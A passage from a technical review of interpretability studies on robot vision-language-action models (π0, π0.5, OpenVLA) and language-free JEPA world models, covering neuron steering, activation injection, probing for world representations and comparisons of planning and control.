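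Grant and colleagues say that a small error can make the model choose the wrong bin, and that such errors accumulate over the seven tokens. Choosing an adjacent bin would change a movement by only 0.008, so this explanation requires errors that land in more distant bins. Such errors are possible because the output layer scores each bin as a separate token, and the format doesn't require the model's second choice to be adjacent to its first.

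### Matching internal vectors to words

In each transformer layer, neuron i adds a fixed vector wᵢ to the residual stream, multiplied by the neuron's current activity aᵢ(x):

output = Σ aᵢ(x) wᵢ

Häon and colleagues applied the logit lens, normally used on activations, to each fixed vector and listed the vector's highest-scoring tokens. In PaliGemma, the vision-language model on which π0 is based, the top tokens for one vector included "mouse", "keyboard" and the French "clavier". For another, the top four were names of photo websites, such as Shutterstock.

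The researchers sampled ten vectors from each of the 18 layers in PaliGemma and in π0. They looked for vectors where at least four of the top 30 tokens shared a pattern, and found them at similar rates in both models. Robot training therefore seems to leave much of the vocabulary's organisation in place. But similar rates don't show that any particular vector kept its meaning, and the standard is lenient and depends on the researchers' judgement of what counts as a pattern.

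The researchers steered the models by choosing groups of neurons whose top tokens concerned speed, height or direction and holding their activity at a fixed value. They first tried this with OpenVLA on ten tasks from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm handles household objects. On average, the gripper moved 27.7% further with the "fast" neurons active than with the "slow" ones, and it moved 148.5% further in the most favourable setting. The standardised effect sizes ranged from −0.09 to 1.42, so in at least one setting the difference was negligible or slightly reversed. Activating the "up" neurons had about twelve times as much effect in late layers as in early ones.

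The tests on a real arm used π0-FAST, a variant of π0 that outputs tokens. Häon and colleagues trained it on 75 demonstrations of putting a toy penguin in a basket, with lifts of varying height, and 120 of putting a toy seal on a plate at varying speeds. The instructions mentioned neither height nor speed. Over ten runs, activating the "low" neurons gave the lowest paths, and activating the "slow" neurons gave the shortest movements per step. Adding a word such as "low" to the instruction had less effect than activating these neurons, and activating randomly chosen neurons made little difference. Activating the "high" and "fast" neurons, however, barely changed the movements.

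In the speed test, the researchers calculated the command each version would produce but executed only the normal one, so that they could compare all versions in the same situations. The result therefore shows that the commands changed, but not that a slowed arm would still deliver the seal.

Because random neurons had so little effect, this result is good evidence that some vectors connected with words also affect movement. The connection must have formed before the final training, which never labelled a movement as slow. It could come from the text and pictures PaliGemma was trained on, or from π0's earlier robot training, which included instructions.

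Researchers can improve a robot model's performance by steering it along directions that no word defines. In *RoboIRS*, Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers to distinguish activations in π0.5's action module during successful and failed attempts, then steered the model along the directions the classifiers had found. On 15 tasks with unfamiliar backgrounds or object positions, the average success rate rose from 44.4% to 66.2%. The researchers chose by trial whether to add or subtract the direction for each task, rather than assuming that moving away from "failure" would help.

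Grant and colleagues applied a method like that of Häon and colleagues to the vision-language part of π0.5. The share of neurons associated with motion verbs grew from 25.8% in the first layer to 40.3% in the last, while the share associated with objects fell from 22.3% to 17.7%. Their five categories, all relevant to robots, account for 97% of the neurons in the last layer, although Häon and colleagues found vectors with no pattern at all. The method probably puts most neurons in whichever category fits least badly, so the apparent progression from visual input to action may not be real.

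### Injecting one task's activity into another

A robot that has learned to put a can of soup in a basket may fail when someone moves the basket by five centimetres. Grant and colleagues asked whether such a robot locates the objects or repeats a learned path. They studied five VLAs and ACT, a small controller that takes no instructions, in more than 420,000 attempts, nearly all simulated.

They first recorded a model's activations while it completed task A. They then put the robot in task B's scene, gave it B's instruction, and replaced the model's activations with the recorded ones at every time step. In π0.5, they did this in layers 16 and 17 of the action module, at all 50 action positions. The table shows how often the robot still completed task B, and how often its movements resembled A's more than B's. The third column leaves out near-ties.

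| Model | Completed task B | Closer to A, without near-ties | Closer to A, with near-ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 2.6% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 5.0% | 96.4% | 77.9% |
| X-VLA | 0.0% | 99.8% | 52.8% |
| SmolVLA | 0.0% | 52.1% | 52.1% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 0.0% | 57.0% | 6.7% |

The models differ more than the third column suggests. The last column also uses a different measure for X-VLA and GR00T, gripper velocity, so its values aren't exactly comparable across models.

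Grant and colleagues conclude that VLAs store "motor programs" tied to absolute positions in the workspace. In π0.5, though, the injection's location almost guarantees the result. Activations recorded in scene A replace everything at layer 17, the last of the action module's 18 layers (numbered from 0), so scene B can barely influence the commands and the robot repeats its output from A. A random vector of the same size made the robot's movements resemble A's only 45.5% of the time, about as often as chance, but this shows only that the content of the recording matters. Injection at half strength also worked, which is better evidence because it leaves the current scene some influence.

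Differences between models may also reflect how much the injection replaced. In SmolVLA, the injection changed only what each layer's neurons added to the residual stream, so information about the real scene could still pass through. Grant and colleagues instead attribute SmolVLA's resistance to the way it interleaves its vision-language and action layers.

They repeated the test with π0.5 on a real UR10e arm. When they injected activations from a block-stacking task, the arm reached for the blocks in all 26 attempts, although the instruction was about a soft toy. The reverse injection worked in 18 of 26 attempts, and without injection the arm never carried out the other task. The researchers then moved the object by 10–15 centimetres. With injection, the arm reached for the old position in all 50 attempts, but without it the arm went to the new one. The normal model was evidently not just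 repeating a recorded position. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) reports something similar in simulation, where π0.5 sometimes chose the wrong object but still followed that object when it moved.

Ordinary failures are more convincing evidence that position matters. On a version of LIBERO with objects in new places, π0.5's success rate fell from 92–98% to 8–38%. On one task in the original benchmark, it failed from all 25 starting arrangements in one series, but succeeded from 23 and 20 of the 25 in the two neighbouring series. These results show that the model is brittle, but not whether the fault lies in its vision, its choice of goal or its movements.

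### What the instruction controls

The importance of the instruction depends on how clearly the scene indicates the task. In one set of LIBERO tasks, the robot picks up a different object in each scene, so the image often reveals the task. In another set, the robot has different goals in the same scene. Grant and colleagues compared success rates with the correct instruction and with an empty one.

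| Model | Different objects, correct | Different objects, empty | Different goals, correct | Different goals, empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 91.0 | 31.6 | 92.6 | 5.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100.0 | 96.0 | 98.0 | 12.0 |
| X-VLA | 100.0 | 60.0 | 94.0 | 10.0 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93.0 | 70.0 | 97.0 | 0.0 |

SmolVLA fell from 89.2% to zero even on the tasks with different objects. So the models do use language, although OpenVLA-OFT hardly needs it when the image is enough.

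A robot model can use an instruction without understanding it. When Grant and colleagues told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 attempts. "Not" is one of the logical operators that Quilty-Dunn and colleagues list for a language of thought, but here it had no visible effect on behaviour. A robot trained by imitation has little chance to learn the word, because every demonstration shows an action to perform.

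The researchers also changed the object's name in π0.5's instructions and found no significant change in where the gripper ended up. They conclude that the model needs an object's name to start a task but does not use it to determine where to move. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* casts doubt on this. In scenes with several possible goals, altered instructions made π0.5 carry out other tasks from its demonstrations. A readout of the model's internal representation of the scene and instruction correctly predicted the task in 34 of 45 cases, compared with 22 for the wording alone. The instructions therefore affected which familiar task the robot carried out, even when it was not the one requested.

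Grant and colleagues have stronger evidence of this kind. They replaced the instruction with a filler string of function words of the same length, then added the average difference between the activations for the true instruction and those for the filler to the activations in the vision-language part. The table shows how often the robot completed the intended task, in per cent.

| Condition | π0.5 | SmolVLA | X-VLA | GR00T N1.5 | OpenVLA-OFT |
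|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True instruction | 93 | 92 | 96 | 91 | 100 |
| Filler | 8 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 20 |
| Filler, with the edit | 75 | 52 | 56 | 93 | 27 |
| Filler, with a random edit | 4 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 20 |
| Filler, with another task's edit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In four of the five models, the edit largely or partly restored the goal, and the two controls did not. The exception, OpenVLA-OFT, has no separate vision-language part. In π0.5, adding a single direction at every position of the instruction was enough, but in SmolVLA the edit had to differ from word to word.

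The edit works only for tasks the robot can already do, and the researchers did not test it against a competing instruction. It also does not show that the model represents "put the bowl on the stove" as parts that can recombine, because the direction may stand for the whole task. Grant and colleagues cite a study with some evidence of recombination, in which blending the text activations of two tasks made π0 chain parts of both into a new task.

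### The vision-language part and the action module

Grant and colleagues propose that the vision-language part selects the goal and the action module produces the movement. The restored goals support the first part of this proposal, and injections into SmolVLA support the second. Injecting recorded activations into the action module overrode the current task in 78.6% of attempts, compared with 25.6% for the vision-language part. Injections into the action module sent the arm to the wrong place, while those into the vision-language part tended to make it stall. Probes also recovered the physical state of the scene much better from SmolVLA's action module than from its vision-language part.

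π0.5's action module also contains some information about the goal. Probes could identify the goal from the module's last layer 62.6% of the time, compared with a peak of 76.4% in the vision-language part. But when the researchers replaced only the 20 dimensions that best distinguished goals in the action module, the robot usually still completed its original task, so those dimensions don't seem to control which task the robot performs.

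The evidence for the role of vision is weaker. Grant and colleagues say that visual context dominates, partly because injecting activations from π0.5's vision-language part let the model recover from an empty instruction, raising success from 6% to 80% on tasks with different goals. But they had recorded those activations with the correct instruction present, so the activations could have carried the instruction as well as visual information.

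They also say that the models' grounding, the link between words and what the camera shows, is intact because it is "over 99% decodable", so failures must arise in the action pathway. The figure seems to be based on probes that identified which kind of prompt a model received, with 99.3% accuracy in π0.5. Because the prompt is part of the input, a probe can do this even if the model hasn't linked "bowl" to the bowl in the picture. Another group saw similar failures in π0.5 on a physical robot and attributed them to changes in the visual encoder. Testing a probe for the named object's position on failed attempts made after the object had moved would help to decide between the two explanations.

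### Which words change the commands

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) studied smaller changes in wording and where in the action module they have an effect. They altered the instructions for 10,000 recorded time steps from LIBERO in five ways: substituting synonyms, using more general words (such as "fruit" for "apple"), reversing directions ("right" for "left"), naming objects absent from the scene, and leaving the instruction empty.

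They then applied activation patching to π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, a newer version of Nvidia's model. They ran the model with the altered instruction, restored one layer's activations from the run with the original instruction, and measured how far this changed the error of the predicted commands:

effect = error with the restored layer − error without it

This takes a separate run for every layer, so they mainly used an approximation that multiplies the change in activations by the gradient of the error.

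By this approximation, reversing directions had the largest effects in the early layers of both models. Naming an absent object had little more effect than using a synonym in GR00T and little effect in π0.5. This may be because a robot that sees only one suitable object can ignore a wrong noun. In GR00T, the effects were mainly in the first ten or so of the 32 layers.

The location is less certain for π0.5. The approximation pointed to its earliest layers, a region around layer 6, and the last third of the module, but its results had a correlation of only 0.09 with those of full activation patching, compared with 0.95 for GR00T. For reversed directions in π0.5, the two methods gave effects of opposite sign.

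Wulff and Cangelosi measured error against the original demonstration, even when the altered instruction called for a different action. If "left" becomes "right", the model's commands should depart from the demonstration whether it interprets the new word correctly or the change merely disrupts its output. Their results therefore show that words influence the commands, but not that the models interpret those words correctly. They also did not test the altered instructions on a real or simulated robot.

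### What robot training adds

A VLA adds a code for movements to the vision-language model it is built on. In OpenVLA and π0, Häon and colleagues found action tokens among the top tokens of vectors in every layer, most often in the last. They estimate that robot training repurposed less than a quarter of the neurons to predict actions. Further training of π0-FAST on a particular robot mainly changed which action tokens the vectors favoured. The words most common in that robot's instructions became only 1.2 times as frequent among the top tokens. This study makes the most direct comparison with an original vision-language model, but it covers only what the vocabulary can express. Lists of tokens would not reveal a new representation of how a cup tips when the gripper touches its rim, for example.

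Grant and colleagues compared OpenVLA with OpenVLA-OFT after both had trained on the same LIBERO tasks. The models' average activations were nearly identical through the first half of the network, with a cosine similarity above 0.999, but the similarity fell to 0.92–0.94 in the last layer. The change from representing actions as tokens to representing them as continuous numbers therefore mostly affected the late layers. Both models had trained on robot data, so the comparison cannot show how that training changed the vision-language model they started from.

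Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, looked for something that robot training might plausibly create, a model of how the scene will change. They used 400 LIBERO episodes with 66,931 time steps. For each step t, they averaged the vectors of the image patches into one vector e(t), and calculated how it would change over the next K steps:

Δe = e(t + K) − e(t)

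They then trained probes to predict Δe from the activations in one of four layers at step t. They predicted the change because consecutive scenes look so alike that a probe could predict the next scene well by copying the current one. The table shows the R² of the best probe on held-out steps for each set of tasks.

| Steps ahead (K) | Long tasks | Different goals | Different objects | Spatial relations |
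|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| 30 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Accuracy rises with K because most of the change over a single step is noise. Linear probes did at least as well as small neural networks, and middle layers usually did better than late ones.

The researchers used two controls to check that the probes' success was not due to the probes alone. They shuffled the changes so that each was paired with the wrong step, and none of the 123 probes could then predict them. They also trained probes on the image vectors that enter the language model. Probes trained on the activations always did better than these, usually by more than the margin of error. This comparison addresses Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's condition for a learned world model, that no equally simple function could get the same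 information from the input.

The second control is weaker than it looks, because averaging the image vectors discards much of the information about where things are. The network's layers can add some of that information to the vectors before the researchers average them, so the activations may just describe the present scene better. In a practised task, the present scene largely determines the next one. If the arm always lowers when it is above the bowl, knowing its position is enough to predict the change.

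Molinari and colleagues did not test whether a probe could predict what would happen after two different actions in the same situation, which a world model in LeCun's sense must be able to do. They also did not change the activations to see whether the robot behaved differently, and they say that averaging over patches prevented this.

They also compared OpenVLA with an early version of it, which gave little evidence of such predictions, and with versions trained further on LIBERO, which gave less evidence than OpenVLA did. The result for the early version suggests that more robot training helps. The results for the LIBERO versions are harder to reconcile with a world model that guides the arm, since this kind of further training normally makes a VLA good at a particular set of tasks.

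Molinari and colleagues did not test the vision-language model that OpenVLA was built from. If the same kind of probe, trained on that model's activations for the same images, did as well as it did on OpenVLA, the information would have come from training on images and text. If it did much worse, the information would probably have come from robot training, and researchers could then ask whether the robot uses it.

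## Control models that plan without language

Molinari and colleagues could not show whether OpenVLA predicts the results of actions it does not take. Some robot models are designed to make such predictions. They learn from video and recorded movements, contain no language model, and choose an action by predicting the result of each candidate. Robots can grasp and place objects this way, but mostly over short distances and when a person supplies a picture of the goal. No study has yet compared these models fairly with robot models built on language models.

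### Searching for an action

V-JEPA 2-AC (for "action-conditioned") is the robot version of V-JEPA 2. Assran and colleagues kept the video encoder unchanged and trained a new predictor of about 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm that people controlled remotely. The video had no labels for the task or for whether it succeeded. For each frame, the predictor P receives the encoder's vectors z, the arm's state s and an action a, and learns to predict the next frame's vectors. The state is seven numbers for the gripper's position, rotation and opening, and the action is the change in those numbers before the next frame.

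To give the robot a task, a person supplies a picture of the goal. The encoder turns the current view into z and the goal picture into z(goal), and a planner looks for the action that minimises

distance = ‖P(a, s, z) − z(goal)‖₁

Suppose two numbers were enough to describe a scene, and the goal were (0.6, 0.2). If P predicts (0.5, 0.1) for one action and (0.1, 0.6) for another, the distances are 0.2 and 0.9, so the planner ranks the first action higher. The real representation has about 360,000 numbers per frame. The planner draws 800 random candidate actions, keeps the best ones, draws new ones near them, and repeats this ten times. The robot then moves, takes a new picture and starts again.

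This procedure meets the two requirements for a world model in LeCun's sense, because the model predicts the results of different actions in the same situation and its choices depend on those predictions. The predictions are only roughly right. In one reaching test, the researchers compared different actions in the same scene, and the action with the smallest predicted distance pointed in the correct direction but was only about half as long as it should have been.

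V-JEPA 2-AC probably doesn't use the circular code for direction of motion that Joseph and colleagues found in V-JEPA 2. It encodes each frame separately, and a single frame doesn't show which way something is moving. The predictor would have to infer the direction from the sequence of frames and actions.

### Success in two unfamiliar labs

Assran and colleagues tested the model in two labs that do not appear in its training data, with ten trials of each task per lab. They compared it with Octo, a robot model that can take its goal as an instruction or an image. They trained Octo further on the same collection of robot recordings and gave it image goals. The table shows average success rates in per cent.

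| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100 | 100 |
| Grasp a cup | 65 | 15 |
| Grasp a box | 25 | 0 |
| Move while holding a cup | 75 | 15 |
| Move while holding a box | 75 | 70 |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80 | 15 |
| Pick up and place a box | 65 | 10 |

Twenty trials per task give only rough estimates of success rates. V-JEPA 2-AC grasped the box in 25% of the grasping trials but placed it correctly in 65% of the pick-and-place trials, which also require a grasp.

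The researchers also planned with Cosmos, a video generator from Nvidia that they had adapted to predict the results of actions. It took four minutes to choose each action, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2-AC, and never completed a pick-and-place task. Cosmos may have done worse partly because it is so slow that the search covered only 80 candidates at a time.

People did some of the planning for V-JEPA 2-AC. In the reported comparison with Cosmos, the system planned only one action ahead. For pick-and-place tasks, the researchers supplied three pictures of the object (in the gripper, near its destination and in place), and the system moved from one to the next after a fixed number of steps. The researchers also tried several camera positions until one worked well.

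A goal picture is a non-linguistic instruction, and it has the limits that Browning and LeCun describe for pictures. For example, it has to show a cup in one particular place, so it can't express "anywhere on the table" or "not on the plate". Assran and colleagues suggest connecting such control models to language models so that people can state goals in words.

### Training prediction and control together

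V-JEPA 2-AC's encoder learned from video before the robot training began, so the need to choose actions had no influence on what it represents. Fu, Siebert and colleagues (2026), in *LeWAM*, train an encoder, a predictor and a controller together from scratch. In simulation, their model has about 17 million parameters and compresses each view into 192 numbers. It minimises

loss = prediction error + action error + 0.04 × collapse penalty

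The first error measures how far the predicted representation after five actions is from the actual one. The second measures how closely the controller reproduces recorded actions. The controller generates its actions from random noise, as π0.5's action module does. The penalty prevents collapse by pushing the representations of different scenes towards a bell-shaped distribution that is equally wide in every direction.

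To plan, the controller generates several sequences of actions and the predictor estimates the result of each. The planner then adjusts the sequences to bring the predicted result closer to the goal. Because the search starts from plausible actions, LeWAM makes about 52 plans a second on average, compared with 1.6 for LeWorldModel (LeWM), an earlier JEPA that searches from random actions.

On ten simulated tasks with nearby goals, LeWAM succeeded in 93.5% of attempts on average and LeWM in 50.9%. The gap was largest in Transport, a two-armed task, where LeWAM succeeded in 83.3% of attempts and LeWM in 2.8%. On ToolHang the scores were 94.7% and 35.4%, but a robot that never moves scores 22.7% there because some starting positions already count as success. The next table gives success rates, in per cent, for goals 100 steps away.

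| Task | LeWAM | LeWM |
|---|---|---|
| Push a T-shaped block | 43.3 | 2.7 |
| Move a cube | 82.0 | 4.0 |
| Scene with a drawer, window and buttons | 56.0 | 36.0 |
| Button puzzle | 3.3 | 0.7 |

Most of LeWAM's success comes from the controller. With nearby goals on the same four tasks, the controller alone succeeded in 86.7% of attempts, and adding planning raised this only to 91.5%. When Fu and colleagues removed the controller and searched from random actions, as LeWM does, LeWAM did better than LeWM at moving the cube (86.0% against 63.8%) but worse at pushing the block (84.0% against 92.4%). Learning to act therefore doesn't reliably make the model better at predicting the results of actions.

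### What LeWAM's representation contains

Fu and colleagues trained linear probes on the representation to predict the state of the objects, the state of the robot's body, and the next actions in the recording. The table shows the probes' R².

| Task | Objects, LeWAM | Objects, LeWM | Body, LeWAM | Body, LeWM | Actions, LeWAM | Actions, LeWM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push block | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
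| Move cube | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| Scene | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.07 |
| Button puzzle | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.16 |

Training a model to act makes the robot's body and its movements easier to read, but not the objects around it. The result for actions is unsurprising because the model has to output them, so this information is not emergent in the sense that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg define. In the puzzle, LeWAM's representation of the objects was harder to read than LeWM's, yet LeWAM reached nearby goals in 74% of attempts in the test of different distances, compared with 10% for LeWM. Either LeWAM needs less information about the objects than the probe tests for, or it stores that information in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

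Having to output actions also helps keep a model's representation informative, because a model that must output different actions in different situations can't represent every situation in the same way. On the block-pushing task without the collapse penalty, probes of LeWM had an R² of 0.00 for everything, while probes of LeWAM still reached 0.88 for objects and 0.85 for the body.

In a small navigation test, half of the demonstrations went through an upper door and half through a lower one. LeWAM's controller used both doors. A version that predicted a single average action mostly took the lower door and sometimes hit the wall. The controller can therefore represent two options without words, although the test examined its movements and not its activations.

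Fu and colleagues did not test whether changing the information that the probes decoded would alter the robot's behaviour. The planner uses the distance between whole representations, so nobody knows how much the decoded information contributes to its choices.

Hegde, Popov and colleagues (2026) describe a separate Nvidia model, also called LeWAM, in *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model*. They report that probes recover both robot and object state more accurately from this model than from LeWM. The model also learns to predict backwards in time and to infer which action connected two views, which may explain the difference. The researchers warn that a planner with a free choice of actions can pick ones that look good only because the model's prediction is wrong.

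### When a JEPA recovers the variables of its world

Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) prove in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* that, under certain conditions, training without words gives a model all the variables that describe a scene, such as the angle of each joint. LeJEPA, the training method that introduced LeWAM's collapse penalty, trains an encoder on pairs of related views, such as two frames of a video. It brings the representations of each pair together, while the penalty keeps those of different scenes apart.

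The theorem assumes that:

- The world's variables are independent, and each follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution.
- From one view to the next, each variable keeps a fixed fraction ρ of its value and gains random noise, in amounts that leave its overall distribution unchanged.
- The encoder outputs as many numbers as there are variables and achieves both training goals perfectly.

If z is the list of true variables and h(z) the encoder's output, then

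h(z) = Qz

where Q is a rotation or a mirror reflection. The encoder has recovered every variable, up to a turn of the whole space.

This is because distorting the variables makes the two views harder to match. If ρ is 0.9, a variable has a correlation of 0.9 between views, but a feature based on its square has a correlation of only 0.9², or 0.81, and one based on its cube 0.9³, or about 0.73. The encoder therefore matches the views best by using only undistorted variables. Klindt and colleagues also prove that, among worlds with independent variables, stable distributions and additive noise, the guarantee holds only if the variables are normally distributed.

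Rotation mixes the variables without losing information. If two joint angles are 10° and 20°, a rotation by 45° can turn them into 21.2 and 7.1. Neither number corresponds to a single joint, but a linear probe can recover both angles. Straight-line distances also stay the same, so a planner that depends only on them would choose the same actions as one that had the true variables. V-JEPA 2-AC uses a sum of absolute differences as its distance, which does change under rotation.

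The proof doesn't require language, but it assumes normally distributed variables. A direction of motion, which wraps around, is not normally distributed, and neither is a button that is either on or off. The theorem also covers only the state of the world, so it doesn't guarantee that a model will learn what its actions do, which it needs to know to plan.

### A simulated arm with two joints

Klindt and colleagues tested the theorem with pictures of a simulated arm whose position depends on two joint angles. When they drew the angles from a normal distribution and used closely related pairs, the encoder recovered the angles with an R² of 0.95. They then trained it on pairs of frames from 10,000 recorded episodes of arm movement. With frames eight steps apart, probes recovered the two angles with R² values of 0.80 and 0.78. With neighbouring frames, the values were 0.71 and −0.03, so the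 probe failed to recover the second angle. The angles, in turn, never explained more than half of the variation in the representation.

Klindt and colleagues attribute the weaker result to a goal-directed policy that kept the arm in a small part of its range, and they recommend training data that resembles a random walk. The experiment doesn't isolate this cause, because the two joints also changed at different rates and their angles wrapped around, which both violate the theorem's assumptions. Fu and colleagues also describe a set of 10,000 recordings of this arm, released with LeWM, as the product of random movements. If Klindt and colleagues used that set, a goal-directed policy cannot explain the result.

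The theorem also does not require even coverage of the range, as in a uniform distribution. In a separate test with artificial variables, recovery was best for a normal distribution, which concentrates on middle values, and worse for flatter ones.

The difference did affect a simple form of planning. The researchers drew a straight line between the representations of a start picture and a goal picture and found the arm positions closest to it. Across 30 pairs of pictures, the encoder trained on normally distributed angles gave paths about as short as those planned with the true angles, while the other encoder gave longer paths.

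### A comparison based on instructions

A model that recovers the variables of its world without language may still arrange them differently from a model trained on text. *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations* reports that representations learned through action closely resemble those of language models, but it compares representations of sentences, so the result may not apply to models that plan without language.

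The researchers trained a small network to control an agent on a two-dimensional grid with balls, boxes and keys. The agent received a picture of its surroundings and an instruction such as "pick up the blue key", and learned to copy the actions of a program that solves the tasks. The part of the network that processes instructions had no prior language training, so it learned only from this imitation.

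They then took the vectors this part produced for all 108 possible instructions, before the network combined them with the picture. They gave the same 108 sentences to language models and to the text encoders of two image-trained models, CLIP and BLIP, so the comparison included no pictures, scenes or movements. They measured agreement by shared nearest neighbours, as Huh and colleagues did for pictures and captions. The table gives each model's agreement with the action-trained network.

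| Neighbours (k) | Qwen | Llama | BLIP | CLIP | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| 15 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.13 |

The 0.70 agreement with Llama for 15 neighbours looks high next to the 0.83 to 0.93 between language models, but much of it could come from both models grouping sentences that begin with the same words. The instructions combine six action phrases, six colours and three objects, so each action phrase appears in exactly 18 of them. The first three columns rise almost in proportion to k, as they would if two models shared groups of about 20 sentences but ordered the sentences at random within each group.

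Random vectors are too weak a baseline to rule out that the agreement comes from the sentences themselves. An untrained copy of the network, or a simple count of shared words, would show how much of it does. The instructions in the agent's input therefore severely limit the conclusion. The study shows that learning to act can organise instructions somewhat as language models do, but it doesn't test whether an agent represents a key, or the movement of picking it up, in the same way. To test that, researchers would need to compare the network's activations while the agent acts, preferably in an agent that never receives instructions.

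### Comparison with language-based robot models

V-JEPA 2-AC did much better than Octo, but Octo received goal pictures in that test, so the test did not measure how well Octo follows instructions. Fu and colleagues made the nearest direct comparison, training four systems on a physical robot arm with between 13 and 34 minutes of demonstrations for each task. The table shows successes out of 30.

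| System | Pick and place a T-shaped block | Push the block | Stack rolls of tape | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy (no language) | 19 | 16 | 0 | 38.9% |
| LeWAM with V-JEPA 2.1's encoder | 15 | 12 | 5 | 35.6% |
| LeWAM from scratch | 16 | 8 | 6 | 33.3% |
| π0.5 (vision-language-action) | 14 | 3 | 9 | 28.9% |

LeWAM trained from scratch succeeded in only four more of the 90 trials than π0.5, a difference that chance could easily produce. LeWAM also ran without planning, so the test compared two controllers that imitate demonstrations. π0.5 may have been at a disadvantage, because the researchers trained only its action module and left the vision-language part unchanged. Each LeWAM model also learned a single task, so π0.5 could not benefit from its ability to choose among tasks by instruction.

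*Toward Unified Robot Learning* (Mehta, Hazarika and colleagues, 2026) says that researchers typically develop vision-language-action models and world models in isolation. World models take a goal picture, which gives the exact position of every object, while vision-language-action models take an instruction, which leaves the robot to work out the positions. Equal success rates would therefore not mean that the tasks were equally difficult.

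Models that combine the two approaches could support a fairer test. *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a world model so that it can take an instruction as a kind of high-level action. *JEPA-WAM* (2026) predicts future V-JEPA representations with a network that starts from the language model Qwen, while *V-JEPA Policy* (2026) trains its predictor and action module from scratch on a frozen visual encoder. Researchers could train one combined system twice on the same demonstrations, starting the predictor once from a language model and once from random weights, and give both versions the same goals.
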